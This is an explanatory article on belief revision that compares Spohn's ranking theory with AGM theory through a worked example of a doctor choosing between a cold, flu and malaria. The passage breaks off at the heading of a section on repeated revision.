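# Plausibility rankings and belief revision: conditioning on evidence the agent did not anticipate

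## Ranking possibilities by plausibility

Belief revision, a subject in logic, epistemology and computer science, is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new evidence arrives. If the evidence is consistent with what the agent already believes, the agent can simply add it. If the evidence contradicts those beliefs, the agent has to give up at least one of them, and deductive logic does not determine which. In ordinal models of belief, the agent decides by ranking the ways the world might be from most to least plausible, and it revises the ranking as evidence comes in.

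The two main families of such models are AGM theory and ranking theory. AGM theory is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the field grew out of programmers' procedures for updating databases and philosophical work on how theories and probability judgments should change. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn set out ranking theory in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* in 1988. A ranking contains the kind of order that AGM theory relies on and adds numerical distances, so both theories can be described in terms of ranks.

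Both theories have difficulty with evidence that the agent had ruled out or had never thought of.

### Possibilities, propositions and algebras

A doctor sees a patient with a fever and considers three explanations, a cold (C), flu (F) or malaria (M), assuming that exactly one is correct. The doctor has not yet checked whether the patient has a rash (r). Three diagnoses, each with or without a rash, make six possibilities. A possibility is a complete way things might be, described in as much detail as the model allows, and W is the set of all possibilities.

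Philosophers often call possibilities "possible worlds", but how much detail they include depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of someone who wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna and has no interest in whether that person is left-handed. In *Ranking Theory*, Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn likewise allow possibilities that cover only a few things of interest. The doctor's six combinations of symptoms and causes leave out the patient's age, the day of the week and every disease other than the three. This keeps the model small enough to use, but it also means that the model cannot represent some evidence.

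A proposition is a set of possibilities, and it is true at exactly the possibilities in that set. For example, "The patient has a rash" is the set of the three possibilities with a rash. The negation of A contains every possibility outside A, "A and B" contains the possibilities in both, and "A or B" contains those in at least one. A entails B when every possibility in A is also in B. W is true at every possibility, and the empty set ∅, which represents the contradiction, is true at none.

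This way of modelling belief treats the agent as, in effect, a perfect logician. Logically equivalent sentences pick out the same set of possibilities, so the agent cannot believe one and doubt the other, however hard it is to prove them equivalent. Isaac Levi, who posed many of the field's problems in the 1970s, defended this idealization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief revision, Levi took the model to describe what agents have committed themselves to believing, and real people usually fall short of their commitments.

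An algebra is the collection of propositions that the agent can represent. Huber's *Ranking Theory* defines an algebra as containing ∅, containing not-A if it contains A, and containing "A or B" if it contains both A and B. It therefore also contains "A and B". The largest algebra over the doctor's six possibilities has 2⁶ = 64 propositions, one for every set of possibilities. A doctor who thinks only about diagnoses and never about skin has a smaller algebra over the same six, with eight propositions: ∅, C, F, M, the three ways of joining two diagnoses with "or", and W. None of these is equivalent to "the patient has a rash", so the doctor has no attitude toward that proposition, which is different from thinking it unlikely or suspending judgment about it.

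### Why a list of beliefs is not enough

The simplest description of what someone believes is a list of propositions, or belief set. Rationality is usually taken to require that the propositions be consistent, meaning that at least one possibility lies in all of them, and that the list include everything that follows from them. Spohn points out that we can then replace the list with a single proposition, the set of possibilities that all the beliefs leave open. The agent believes A exactly when that set lies inside A. If the doctor believes that the patient has a cold and no rash, the set has one member.

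Suppose the agent accepts some evidence E. If E overlaps the set of open possibilities, Spohn takes the overlap as the new set. The agent has no cause to drop an old belief, and no good reason to add one that the old beliefs and the evidence don't jointly entail. If E does not overlap the set, the agent's list of beliefs gives almost no guidance. The agent must believe E and stay consistent, so the new set must be a non-empty part of E, but any such part meets these requirements. For example, if the doctor sees a rash and three possibilities include one, the new set could be any of their seven non-empty subsets, and nothing in the doctor's list of beliefs favours one over another.

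Two people with the same beliefs can reasonably revise them differently in response to the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The two sets of basic beliefs have the same logical consequences. When both men learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, but Bob now believes that she will not.

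Abe and Bob differ in how they order possibilities that both had set aside. Among the possibilities in which the party withholds its support, Abe finds those in which Smith votes for the subsidy more plausible, and Bob finds the others more plausible. Given such an ordering, an agent who accepts new evidence considers the most plausible possibilities in which it is true and believes what holds in all of them. Spohn studies schemes that assign a set of open possibilities to each piece of evidence the agent might accept. The resulting beliefs must always be consistent and include the evidence, and further evidence compatible with them must only narrow down the open possibilities. Spohn shows that these schemes correspond one-to-one with orderings of the possibilities by disbelief. The AGM postulates for revision lead to an ordering of the same kind.

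### Ranks

An order of this sort is enough for one change of belief. Ranking theory replaces it with numbers, because a second and third change turn out to depend on how far apart the possibilities stand as well as on which comes first. A ranking function κ assigns to each proposition in the algebra a natural number or ∞, subject to three axioms:

κ(W) = 0

κ(∅) = ∞

κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}

A proposition's rank is the degree to which the agent disbelieves it. Rank 0 means the agent does not disbelieve the proposition, higher ranks mean firmer disbelief, and ∞ means the agent has ruled it out. Huber admits that reading positive numbers as disbelief takes practice, but keeps the convention because it makes the mathematics simplest.

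Under the first axiom the agent does not disbelieve the proposition that is true come what may, and under the second it disbelieves the contradiction as firmly as possible. Most of the work falls to the third. An "or" statement is exactly as hard to believe as the easier of its two halves. In a finite model like the doctor's, this makes it possible to start from single possibilities. Give each one a rank, make sure that at least one has rank 0, and let every other proposition take the rank of its least disbelieved member. Six numbers then fix all 64 ranks. The doctor's six are these:

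| | No rash | Rash |
|---|---|---|
| Cold (C) | 0 | 3 |
| Flu (F) | 1 | 2 |
| Malaria (M) | 6 | 4 |

The numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and have no medical basis. The rank of a rash is the smallest entry in the right-hand column, so κ(r) = min{3, 2, 4} = 2. The rank of flu is the smaller entry in its row, so κ(F) = min{1, 2} = 1. Similarly, κ(C) = 0 and κ(M) = 4.

The agent disbelieves A when κ(A) > 0 and believes A when it disbelieves the negation, that is, when κ(not-A) > 0. A can have rank 0 without being believed, because not-A can also have rank 0, in which case the agent suspends judgment. A and not-A cannot both have positive rank, because together they make up W, which has rank 0, and by the third axiom at least one of them must then have rank 0. The same axiom keeps the belief set closed under "and", so an agent who believes A and believes B also believes "A and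 B". This holds because if not-A and not-B both have positive ranks, then so does "not-A or not-B", which is the negation of "A and B".

The doctor believes that the patient has a cold, since every possibility without a cold has rank 1 or more, and that there is no rash, since κ(r) = 2. The rank of a belief's negation measures how firmly the doctor holds it, which is 1 for the cold, 2 for the absence of a rash, and 4 for the absence of malaria. Only a cold without a rash has rank 0, so the doctor believes each of the 64 propositions that contains this possibility, disbelieves the rest, and suspends judgment on none. If flu without a rash also had rank 0, the doctor would still believe that there was no rash and that the illness was a cold or flu, but would suspend judgment on which.

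The doctor believes in a cold by only a slender margin. Kern-Isberner and colleagues note that belief is vague, and that one may set a stricter standard by counting A as a belief only when κ(not-A) exceeds some number z. The usual choice is z = 0. With z = 1, the doctor would suspend judgment on the cold but still believe that there is no rash. For any choice of z, the three axioms guarantee that the resulting beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence.

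The axioms require rank ∞ only for the contradiction, but they also let an agent give it to a proposition that could be true. Huber calls a ranking function regular when it reserves ∞ for the contradiction, as the doctor's table does. This restriction matters for unexpected evidence because, under Spohn's rules for changing belief, an agent who once disbelieves a proposition to the maximal degree must disbelieve it forever. The original 1988 version of Spohn's theory avoided this by using ordinal numbers, which continue past the natural numbers, and giving ∅ no rank, so that no proposition could have a maximal rank.

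### Conditional ranks

So far the ranks describe what the doctor thinks before looking at the patient's skin. A conditional rank describes what the doctor thinks on the supposition that some proposition is true. For any A of finite rank, the rank of B given A is

κ(B|A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

To suppose that there is a rash, the doctor ignores the left-hand column of the table. A ranking must contain a 0, and the right-hand column has none, so the doctor subtracts κ(r) = 2 from each entry, which preserves the differences between them. Flu goes from 2 to 0, a cold from 3 to 1, and malaria from 4 to 2. Given a rash, the doctor therefore believes that the patient has flu. The left-hand column already contains a 0, so given no rash the ranks stay at 0 for a cold, 1 for flu and 6 for malaria.

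The list of beliefs does not determine these numbers. The doctor believes "there is no rash, or the patient has a cold", because the possibilities that would make it false, flu with a rash and malaria with a rash, have ranks 2 and 4. In elementary logic, that statement is equivalent to "if there is a rash, the patient has a cold". Yet when supposing a rash, the doctor believes the patient has flu. The doctor believes the "or" statement only because he or she does not expect a rash. Kern-Isberner and colleagues make the same observation about an agent who believes of a creature called Tweetie that "it is not a penguin, or it can fly", but also believes that, given it is a penguin, it cannot fly.

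Conditional ranks also show when one proposition counts in favour of another. Malaria has rank 2 given a rash and rank 6 given no rash. The doctor disbelieves malaria either way, but a rash makes it much less implausible. In Kern-Isberner and colleagues' terms, a rash is a reason for malaria, although not one strong enough to produce belief.

Rearranging the definition gives a rule for "and": κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B|A). The rash has rank 2, and malaria given the rash also has rank 2, so malaria with a rash has rank 4, as in the table. This addition is the main formal difference between ranks and the economist G. L. S. Shackle's earlier degrees of "potential surprise", which obeyed much the same axioms. Shackle took the larger of the two numbers, whereas Spohn adds them. Applied to the doctor's conditional ranks, Shackle's rule would give all three possibilities with a rash a value of 2, so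 the doctor could not use these values to rank a cold, flu and malaria once the patient has a rash.

When κ(A) = ∞, the subtraction that defines κ(B|A) has no definite result, so the value has to be set by convention. Huber mentions Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl's suggestion to set it to ∞ for every B, but proposes setting it to 0 for every B except the contradiction. Either convention gives every consistent B the same rank.

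### How ranks differ from probabilities

The rules for ranks resemble those for probabilities. A probability function gives W the value 1 and gives no proposition a negative value, and when A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). The rules for ranks use a minimum instead of a sum and subtraction instead of division. Ranks also run in the opposite direction, since a high rank corresponds to a low probability.

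Spohn compares possibilities under probability to parties fighting over a fixed amount of territory, with a proposition as a team whose strength is the total its members hold. Under ranks, he compares possibilities to runners in a race, where a team does as well as its best runner. The slower runners still matter, because one of them becomes the team's best if the leader falls back. If the rank of flu with a rash rose from 2 to 5, the rank of a rash would rise only to 3, which is the rank of a cold with a rash.

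The two systems run so closely in parallel because ranks can be treated as exponents of an infinitesimal i, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. If the probability of each proposition is of the same order of magnitude as some power of i, the exponent can serve as the proposition's rank. Multiplying probabilities then adds their ranks, and dividing them subtracts their ranks. A sum of probabilities has the order of its largest term, which has the smallest exponent, so addition becomes taking the minimum.

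Replacing i with one tenth gives a rough picture. The three possibilities with a rash then weigh 0.01 for flu, 0.001 for a cold and 0.0001 for malaria. Given a rash, flu has about 90 per cent of the weight, a cold about 9 per cent and malaria a little under 1 per cent. Each share is about a tenth of the one before, which matches the conditional ranks 0, 1 and 2. The picture fails when there are many possibilities, because if i were a tenth, ten possibilities at rank 1 would together weigh as much as one at rank 0. With a true infinitesimal, no finite number of them would, and under the axioms a set of implausible possibilities is no more plausible than its most plausible member.

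Ranks and ordinary probabilities give different accounts of belief, as a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner shows. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. If a probability above 0.99 is enough for belief, the agent believes of every ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one of them will win, so the beliefs contradict one another. In a ranking, a thousand equally plausible winners must share the same rank. At least one possibility must have rank 0, so all of them do, and the agent suspends judgment on each ticket. This keeps the beliefs consistent, but an agent who treats the tickets alike never believes that a particular ticket will lose, however small its chance of winning. Kern-Isberner and colleagues regard the relation between probability and belief as unsettled and develop ranking theory independently, as a theory of belief.

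Spohn saw nothing in ranking theory that corresponds to integration in probability theory, which is used to calculate averages and expected values. The unit of rank is also arbitrary, so doubling every number in the doctor's table would change none of the doctor's beliefs, conditional or otherwise. Unlike probabilities, which have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, ranks have at best a ratio scale, like lengths, even when they are derived from how an agent gives up beliefs.

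### Four situations

Suppose the doctor now receives evidence E. The effect on the doctor's beliefs depends on where E is in the ranking, or on whether it is in the ranking at all.

If the evidence E is consistent with what the doctor already believes, then κ(E) = 0 and the doctor doesn't have to give up any beliefs. This happens, for example, when the doctor finds that the patient's skin is clear, or when a laboratory excludes malaria.

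E may be something that the doctor disbelieves at a finite rank, such as the rash, with κ(r) = 2. The doctor was wrong to believe there was no rash and, it now seems, wrong about the cold, but the table already has flu as the answer, since flu has rank 0 given a rash.

E may also be something the doctor has ruled out. In the table, only the contradiction has this status, but a less cautious doctor might be sure that the patient has never been near a malarial region and give both malaria possibilities rank ∞. If a blood test then comes back positive for malaria, revision is hard because subtracting ∞ from ∞ gives the doctor no order between the two possibilities.

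Finally, the algebra may have no proposition for E. Suppose the laboratory reports dengue, which the doctor never considered and which lies outside all six possibilities. A ranking function assigns ranks only to propositions in its algebra, so the doctor has no rank for dengue, not even ∞, from which to begin a revision. Huber describes a milder version, in which an agent's algebra is "too poor or coarse-grained", as when someone who distinguishes only red wine from white comes across rosé.

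## Revising once when the evidence can be expressed

A rash contradicts what the doctor believes, but the ranking already determines how the doctor should revise those beliefs. AGM theory describes a single change of this kind. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) worked with sentences instead of sets of possibilities. The belief set, K, is a set of sentences and corresponds to the possibilities in which all of them are true. For the doctor, the only such possibility is a cold without a rash.

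### Adding, giving up and revising

AGM theory distinguishes three changes of belief. The easiest is expansion, in which the agent adds a sentence A and gives up nothing. If Cn(X) is the set of everything that follows from X, then

K + A = Cn(K ∪ {A}).

Expansion removes the possibilities in which A is false. For example, a doctor undecided between a cold and flu concludes from a negative flu test that the patient has a cold. The name can mislead because the agent gains beliefs while the set of open possibilities shrinks.

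Expansion fails when the evidence contradicts K. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision: An Introduction*, describes a database which records that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Adding this to the database makes its entries inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the database then implies every sentence in its language.

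The agent therefore needs a way to give up beliefs. In contraction, written K ÷ A, the agent stops believing A without coming to believe not-A. The doctor might give up "no rash" in this way after realising that the light in the room was poor. The doctor must then consider at least one possibility with a rash, alongside the cold without a rash. To decide which possibilities to reopen, the agent takes the largest subsets of K that do not imply A, selects the best of them, and keeps only the sentences that all the selected subsets share. Alchourrón and colleagues call this procedure partial meet contraction.

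The doctor has three such subsets, one for each possibility with a rash, because losing as little of K as possible means readmitting only one possibility. Suppose the doctor selects the subset that readmits flu with a rash. The open possibilities are now a cold without a rash and flu with a rash. The doctor suspends judgment on the rash and the diagnosis, but still believes that the patient does not have malaria and that there is a rash if and only if the illness is flu.

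In revision, written K ∗ A, the agent accepts A and gives up whatever is necessary to stay consistent. The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, breaks this into two steps:

K ∗ A = (K ÷ not-A) + A.

On seeing a rash, the doctor first gives up "no rash", which readmits flu with a rash. The doctor then adds the rash, which removes the cold without one, and so believes that the patient has flu. William Harper's identity runs the other way:

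K ÷ A = K ∩ (K ∗ not-A).

To give up A, the agent works out what it would believe on learning that A is false, and keeps only the old beliefs it would still hold. For "no rash", these are the sentences true both in a cold without a rash and in flu with one, as the doctor found above. Given the two identities, a theory of either contraction or revision is also a theory of the other.

### The eight postulates

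AGM theory sets eight conditions that any rational method of revision should meet, but they do not determine which beliefs an agent should give up. The table lists the conditions in Huber's order; their names vary between authors. The symbol ∈ means "is a member of" and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗A = Cn(K∗A) | The agent believes everything that follows from the revised beliefs. |
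| Success | A ∈ K∗A | The agent believes the evidence. |
| Inclusion | K∗A ⊆ K+A | Revising by A creates no belief that simply adding A would not create. |
| Preservation | If not-A ∉ K, then K ⊆ K∗A | If the evidence is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
| Congruence | If A and B are logically equivalent, then K∗A = K∗B | The wording of the evidence makes no difference. |
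| Consistency | If A is consistent, then K∗A is consistent | Consistent evidence never leads to contradictory beliefs. |
| Superexpansion | K∗(A and B) ⊆ (K∗A)+B | Revising by "A and B" creates no belief that revising by A and then adding B would not create. |
| Subexpansion | If not-B ∉ K∗A, then (K∗A)+B ⊆ K∗(A and B) | If B is compatible with the beliefs revised by A, revising by "A and B" creates every belief that revising by A and then adding B would create. |

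Closure rules out a doctor who concludes that the patient has flu but has no view on whether the patient has "flu or malaria". Success rules out a doctor who accepts a report of a rash but still believes there is none. Consistency rules out a doctor who believes both that there is a rash and that there is none. Congruence requires "neither a cold nor flu" and "malaria" to change the doctor's beliefs in the same way, since they are true in the same possibilities.

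Inclusion stops an agent from adding unsupported beliefs, and Preservation stops it from dropping beliefs needlessly. Suppose a doctor is undecided between a cold and flu, believes the patient has no rash, and learns that a malaria test was negative. Inclusion forbids the doctor to conclude that the patient has flu, because the old beliefs and the test result together do not imply it. Preservation requires the doctor to keep believing that there is no rash.

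The last two postulates concern pieces of evidence that overlap. Suppose the doctor learns that the patient has a rash and concludes that the patient has flu. If the evidence had instead been "a rash, and not malaria", flu would still be possible, so the doctor would have to reach the same conclusion. Ruling out malaria, which the doctor had not concluded anyway, is no reason to switch from flu to a cold.

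Without the last two postulates, the agent has little guidance. When the doctor sees a rash, the first six allow any of the seven sets of rash possibilities. The last two constrain how the agent's choices for different pieces of evidence relate to one another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even all eight permit an agent to discard every old belief whenever the evidence contradicts one of them, and to keep only the evidence and its consequences. A doctor who did this on seeing a rash would also give up any belief about where the clinic is. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed further postulates to protect beliefs unrelated to the evidence.

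### Three ways to pick the result

An agent who satisfies the postulates behaves as if it had fixed an ordering in advance. Three equivalent descriptions of this ordering can be read from the doctor's table.

One is to order sentences by entrenchment, which is how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Gärdenfors's idea was that a law of nature, which explains a great deal, should be more entrenched than a single fact. The order must be transitive. If A entails B, then A is at most as entrenched as B, because an agent who gives up B has to give up A as well. A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts, because the agent can give it up by giving up either. Sentences that the agent does not believe come at the bottom, and only logical truths come at the very top. To revise by A, the agent keeps the sentences that are more entrenched than not-A, adds A, and draws the consequences:

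K ∗ A = Cn({B : B is more entrenched than not-A} ∪ {A}).

In a ranking, the entrenchment of a belief is the rank of its negation. "No rash" has entrenchment 2, so when the agent discovers a rash, it keeps only beliefs above 2. It gives up the belief that the patient has a cold, at 1, and "no rash, or a cold", at exactly 2. It keeps "no rash, or flu", at 3, and "not malaria", at 4. Together, the rash and "no rash, or flu" imply that the patient has flu.

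*Two modellings for theory change* (Grove 1988) arranges possibilities in nested spheres. The innermost sphere contains the possibilities that the agent's beliefs leave open, and the outermost contains all of them. On learning A, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a possibility where A is true, and believes whatever holds in all such possibilities in that sphere. The doctor's innermost sphere contains only a cold without a rash. The next adds flu without a rash, and the third adds flu with a rash. When the doctor learns that the patient has a rash, the third sphere is the smallest that contains a possibility with a rash. The only such possibility in it is flu, so the doctor comes to believe that the patient has flu.

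Grove adapted the spheres from David Lewis's theory of counterfactual conditionals, but centred them on the agent's beliefs, which may be false, rather than on the actual world as Lewis did. Grove also assumed that there is always a smallest sphere overlapping any consistent piece of evidence. Lewis rejected the corresponding assumption for counterfactuals. Grove's assumption holds automatically in a finite model like the doctor's.

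The spheres can also be read as an implausibility order, in which possibilities in inner spheres are less implausible than those further out. Any two possibilities are comparable, the order is transitive, and the least implausible possibilities are exactly those the agent's beliefs leave open. After the agent revises by A, its beliefs leave open exactly the least implausible possibilities in which A is true. Among the possibilities with a rash, the least implausible is flu, at rank 2. A cold and malaria have ranks 3 and 4, but the agent would hold the same belief after a single revision if their ranks were 50 and 51.

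Representation theorems show that if an agent revises by an entrenchment order, a system of spheres or an implausibility order that meets the stated conditions, its revisions satisfy all eight postulates. Conversely, for any method of revision that satisfies the postulates and any belief set K, there is a construction of each kind that yields the same results. Grove proved this for spheres and implausibility orders, and connected revision to an order on sentences only through the spheres. According to a review of Grove's paper in the mathematical database MaRDI, Gärdenfors and the reviewer later proved that connection directly.

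In a finite model, we can recover the order from the revisions by comparing possibilities two at a time, according to what the agent would believe on learning that one of the two is actual. If the doctor learned that the patient had either a cold with a rash or malaria without one, the doctor would believe the former, so it must come before the latter in the order. Superexpansion and Subexpansion ensure that these pairwise comparisons are transitive and agree with the agent's response to larger sets of possibilities.

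Priest and Tanaka (1997), in *On an Error in Grove's Proof*, found that Grove had assumed that the sentences true throughout a set of possibilities always identify that set. This can fail when the language is infinite. If a single possibility is removed from the set of all possibilities, the only sentences true throughout the remainder are the logical truths, which are also true in the removed possibility. Priest and Tanaka repaired the proof, so the theorem stands in classical logic.

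### Counterexamples and Spohn's replies

In *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, Spohn (2014) shows that revision in ranking theory satisfies all eight AGM postulates, provided that the ranking assigns ∞ only to the contradiction. Counterexamples to AGM therefore threaten ranking theory too, and Spohn tries to answer them without changing the postulates.

Success is the most controversial of the six basic postulates, because people often reject surprising information. Friedman and Halpern's *Belief Revision: A Critique* gives the example of a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. The scientist drops a 5-kilogram textbook and a 500-milligram novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial will probably not persuade the scientist that weight makes no difference. Some theories allow for this. In *Credibility Limited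 Revision*, by Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), the agent revises only by sentences it considers credible, and leaves its beliefs unchanged when it receives any other sentence.

Spohn replies that an agent can use ranks to weigh new evidence against old beliefs. If evidence of fixed strength n improves the standing of A relative to not-A by n ranks, the agent comes to believe A only if n is greater than the rank A had before. The doctor disbelieves a rash to degree 2, so a glimpse of strength 1 leaves the doctor still believing there is none, while a closer look of strength 3 changes the doctor's mind. Spohn considers this only a partial defense of Success, because revision can be defined so that Success holds, but ranking theory also describes changes in which it fails. Success holds if "revising by A" means what happens after the agent has accepted A, but then the postulates do not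 determine when the agent should accept it.

In Włodek Rabinowicz's objection to Preservation, I believe on the evidence so far that Paul committed a crime. A witness then unexpectedly gives Paul an alibi. The alibi seems compatible with everything I believed, yet I stop believing that Paul is guilty. Under Preservation, I should have kept that belief.

Spohn replies that the story is at first sight incoherent, because someone who believes Paul guilty also disbelieves that such a witness will turn up, so Preservation does not apply. But Spohn also makes sense of Rabinowicz's intuition by raising the threshold for belief from 0 to 5. If Paul's innocence has rank 6 and the alibi rank 3, then by this stricter standard I believe that Paul is guilty but do not disbelieve the alibi. After I accept the alibi, Paul's innocence falls to rank 3, and I no longer believe that he is guilty, though I remain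 suspicious.

The doctor's table gives the same result if disbelief requires a rank above 2. The doctor then believes that the patient does not have malaria, which has rank 4, and has no belief about the rash, which has rank 2. Learning of the rash lowers malaria's rank to 2, so the doctor loses a belief after receiving compatible evidence. Spohn does not think such cases refute Preservation, which holds whenever any positive rank counts as disbelief. But they show that the postulate depends on the threshold, and Spohn admits to not knowing what logic governs revision under a stricter one.

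Arthur Paul Pedersen has challenged Superexpansion. Given the other postulates, Superexpansion implies that an agent who would believe something after learning A, and would also believe it after learning B, should believe it after learning "A or B". In Pedersen's example, Tom, the president of a country, believes that neither of two other countries will bomb it. If an intelligence officer reports that the first will, Tom still believes that the second will not, and therefore that they will not both attack. The same holds with the countries reversed. But if the officer reports that "one or the other or both" will attack, Tom begins to take seriously the possibility that both will.

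Spohn replies that the officer conveys more than the sentence's literal meaning. Someone who adds "or both" implies that they cannot rule out an attack by both countries. Tom therefore accepts that at least one country will attack and also gives up his belief that they won't both attack, but superexpansion covers only the first change.

The most debated postulate concerns contraction. Recovery says that an agent who gives up A and then adds it back regains every old belief:

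K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A.

AGM contraction by A readmits only possibilities in which A is false, and adding A again removes exactly those. If the doctor gives up "no rash" and then confirms that the skin is clear, the belief in a cold returns. That seems right, but the results in other cases do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. A reliable source later says that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

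Spohn discusses a similar case from Sven Ove Hansson. I believe that George is a murderer and hence a criminal. The district attorney says there is no evidence that George is a criminal, so I give up both beliefs. Then I hear that the police have arrested George, perhaps for something minor, and I accept that he is a criminal. By Recovery, I must again believe that he is a murderer.

Spohn's explanation is that people think of criminality as a scale. Suppose "murderer" has rank 0, "criminal but not a murderer" rank 1, and "not a criminal" rank 2. Giving up "criminal" in the AGM way lowers the last to 0 and leaves the middle at 1, so both ends are more plausible than the middle. People do not normally hold such opinions about a scale. They hear the attorney as adding "let alone a murderer", so they give up "murderer" first and then "criminal". All three ranks are then 0, and people conclude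 from news of the arrest only that George is a criminal of some kind. Recovery holds for each contraction but does not apply to the two taken together.

In Levi's example, I believe that someone tossed a coin and that it landed heads. I come to doubt that anyone tossed it, so I give up both beliefs, and then my doubts disappear. Levi thinks I should now have no view on how the coin landed. Spohn agrees about the normal reading of the case, and again finds more than one contraction in it. "It landed heads" presupposes a toss, so a person who withdraws the belief in the toss also explicitly withdraws the belief in the result, including the belief that if there was a toss, the coin came up heads.

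Levi drew a different lesson and proposed another kind of contraction. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied a related operation, called severe withdrawal, which does not satisfy Recovery. To give up "no rash", the doctor would readmit every possibility of rank 2 or less, including flu without a rash. Confirming that the skin was clear would then leave the doctor undecided between a cold and flu. Oddly, though, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, severe withdrawal makes giving up at least one of them require giving up the other. A scholar who gave up her belief about where her car is would also have to give up her belief about who wrote *The Tempest*, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction without Recovery for logically closed belief sets as an open problem.

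The dispute matters less than it may appear for an agent learning something new. Severe withdrawal readmits extra possibilities, but flu is still the only one with a rash, so the Levi identity gives the same answer as before when the doctor adds the rash.

Spohn concludes that examples alone cannot settle what the postulates should be, because what people convey in conversation affects which changes of belief occur. This protects the postulates from counterexamples but also makes them hard to test. If any apparent violation may be two changes instead of one, support for the postulates has to come from elsewhere, so Spohn rests the case on theoretical arguments for ranking theory.

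### What counts as a belief state

Friedman and Halpern object to how the field argues about postulates. They argue that nobody can judge whether a postulate is reasonable without first saying what an agent's state of belief consists of and what status observations have. For instance, if observations are known to be true, Success is unproblematic, and an agent can never observe a contradiction or anything that conflicts with its earlier observations. But Success can fail when observations are only weighed against existing beliefs, as for the scientist at Pisa.

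An agent's new beliefs depend on how it orders the possibilities as well as on its old beliefs K and the evidence A, although the notation K ∗ A shows only K and A. Abe and Bob started from the same K but ordered the possibilities differently, so they ended up disagreeing about Ms Smith's vote. One can treat the order as part of the operation ∗, so that each agent has its own ∗. But revision under the postulates produces a new belief set and no new order, and there is no reason to suppose that the old order still applies. Friedman and Halpern therefore recommend revising the whole ranking, which matters most when evidence arrives repeatedly.

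Whether a set of postulates is consistent can depend on what one takes the state to be. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four additional postulates for repeated revision. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann showed that one of them contradicts AGM, although Darwiche and Pearl had described a method that satisfied both. Friedman and Halpern explain that both results are correct, because the postulates conflict if ∗ operates on belief sets but are compatible if it operates on richer states such as rankings.

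The choice of language matters just as much. Suppose the language includes conditionals, and an agent believes "if A, then B" exactly when it would believe B after revising by A. Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that this condition, called the Ramsey test, conflicts with the AGM postulates. Friedman and Halpern note in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that the theorem needs at least three mutually exclusive sentences. The three diagnoses are enough to show how the conflict arises.

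Suppose a doctor has no view about which of the three illnesses, cold, flu or malaria, a patient has. The doctor learns that it is a cold or flu, and so now believes "if it is not a cold, it is flu". The doctor then learns that it is a cold. This is compatible with everything the doctor believes, so by Preservation the doctor keeps the conditional. If the doctor had instead learned first that it was a cold or malaria, and then that it was a cold, the same reasoning would have preserved "if it is not a cold, it is malaria". Both sequences produce the same belief set, which contains the original beliefs, "it is a cold", and whatever follows from them. That set must therefore contain both conditionals. If the doctor then learned that it was not a cold, the doctor would have to believe both that it was flu and that it was malaria, which violates Consistency.

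The conflict arises because these conditionals describe the doctor's own dispositions, which change as the doctor learns. According to *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, treating facts about a stable environment as fixed during revision may be reasonable, but treating facts about the agent's beliefs that way is much less so. Spohn also accepts that Preservation is wrong for conditionals and other statements about one's own beliefs, and defends it only for a basic language without them. Levi's solution was to accept the Ramsey test but keep conditionals out of the belief set.

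### One fixed language

AGM theory applies to a language L chosen beforehand. L is closed under negation and conjunction, and its logic includes classical propositional logic. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) notes that the logic is also compact, meaning that whatever follows from a set of sentences follows from finitely many of them. The belief set K and the revised belief set K ∗ A both consist of sentences of L, and the evidence A is a single sentence of L. In each postulate, A and B stand only for sentences of L.

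The possibilities also depend on L. In Grove's construction, a possibility is a maximal consistent set of sentences of L, so two situations that no sentence of L distinguishes count as one possibility. This is true even if L is infinite. If an infinite L has a sentence for dengue, then the agent could already express dengue, and each possibility settles whether the patient has it.

If L has no sentence D for dengue, K ∗ D is undefined, and neither Success nor Consistency applies. The postulates therefore don't require the doctor to believe the laboratory's report or the resulting beliefs to be consistent. By contrast, L does contain contradictions, so the postulates apply to them and imply that an agent who revises by a contradiction ends up believing every sentence of L.

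One could give the doctor a larger language, L′, that includes dengue, along with a new belief set and a new order. Revision within L′ could satisfy all eight postulates, just as revision within L did. But no AGM postulate connects the doctor's belief set and order in L to those in L′, so extensions of the theory to changing awareness have to add such a connection. Without one, a doctor who considered malaria the least plausible diagnosis in L could consider it the most plausible in L′, despite having received no evidence for it.

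## Accepting evidence with a stated firmness and revising again

Evidence rarely arrives all at once, even when the agent's language can express all of it. The doctor sees a rash and concludes that the patient has flu, but an hour later a test rules it out. AGM theory covers the first change of belief but not the second.

### Why AGM theory stops after one revision

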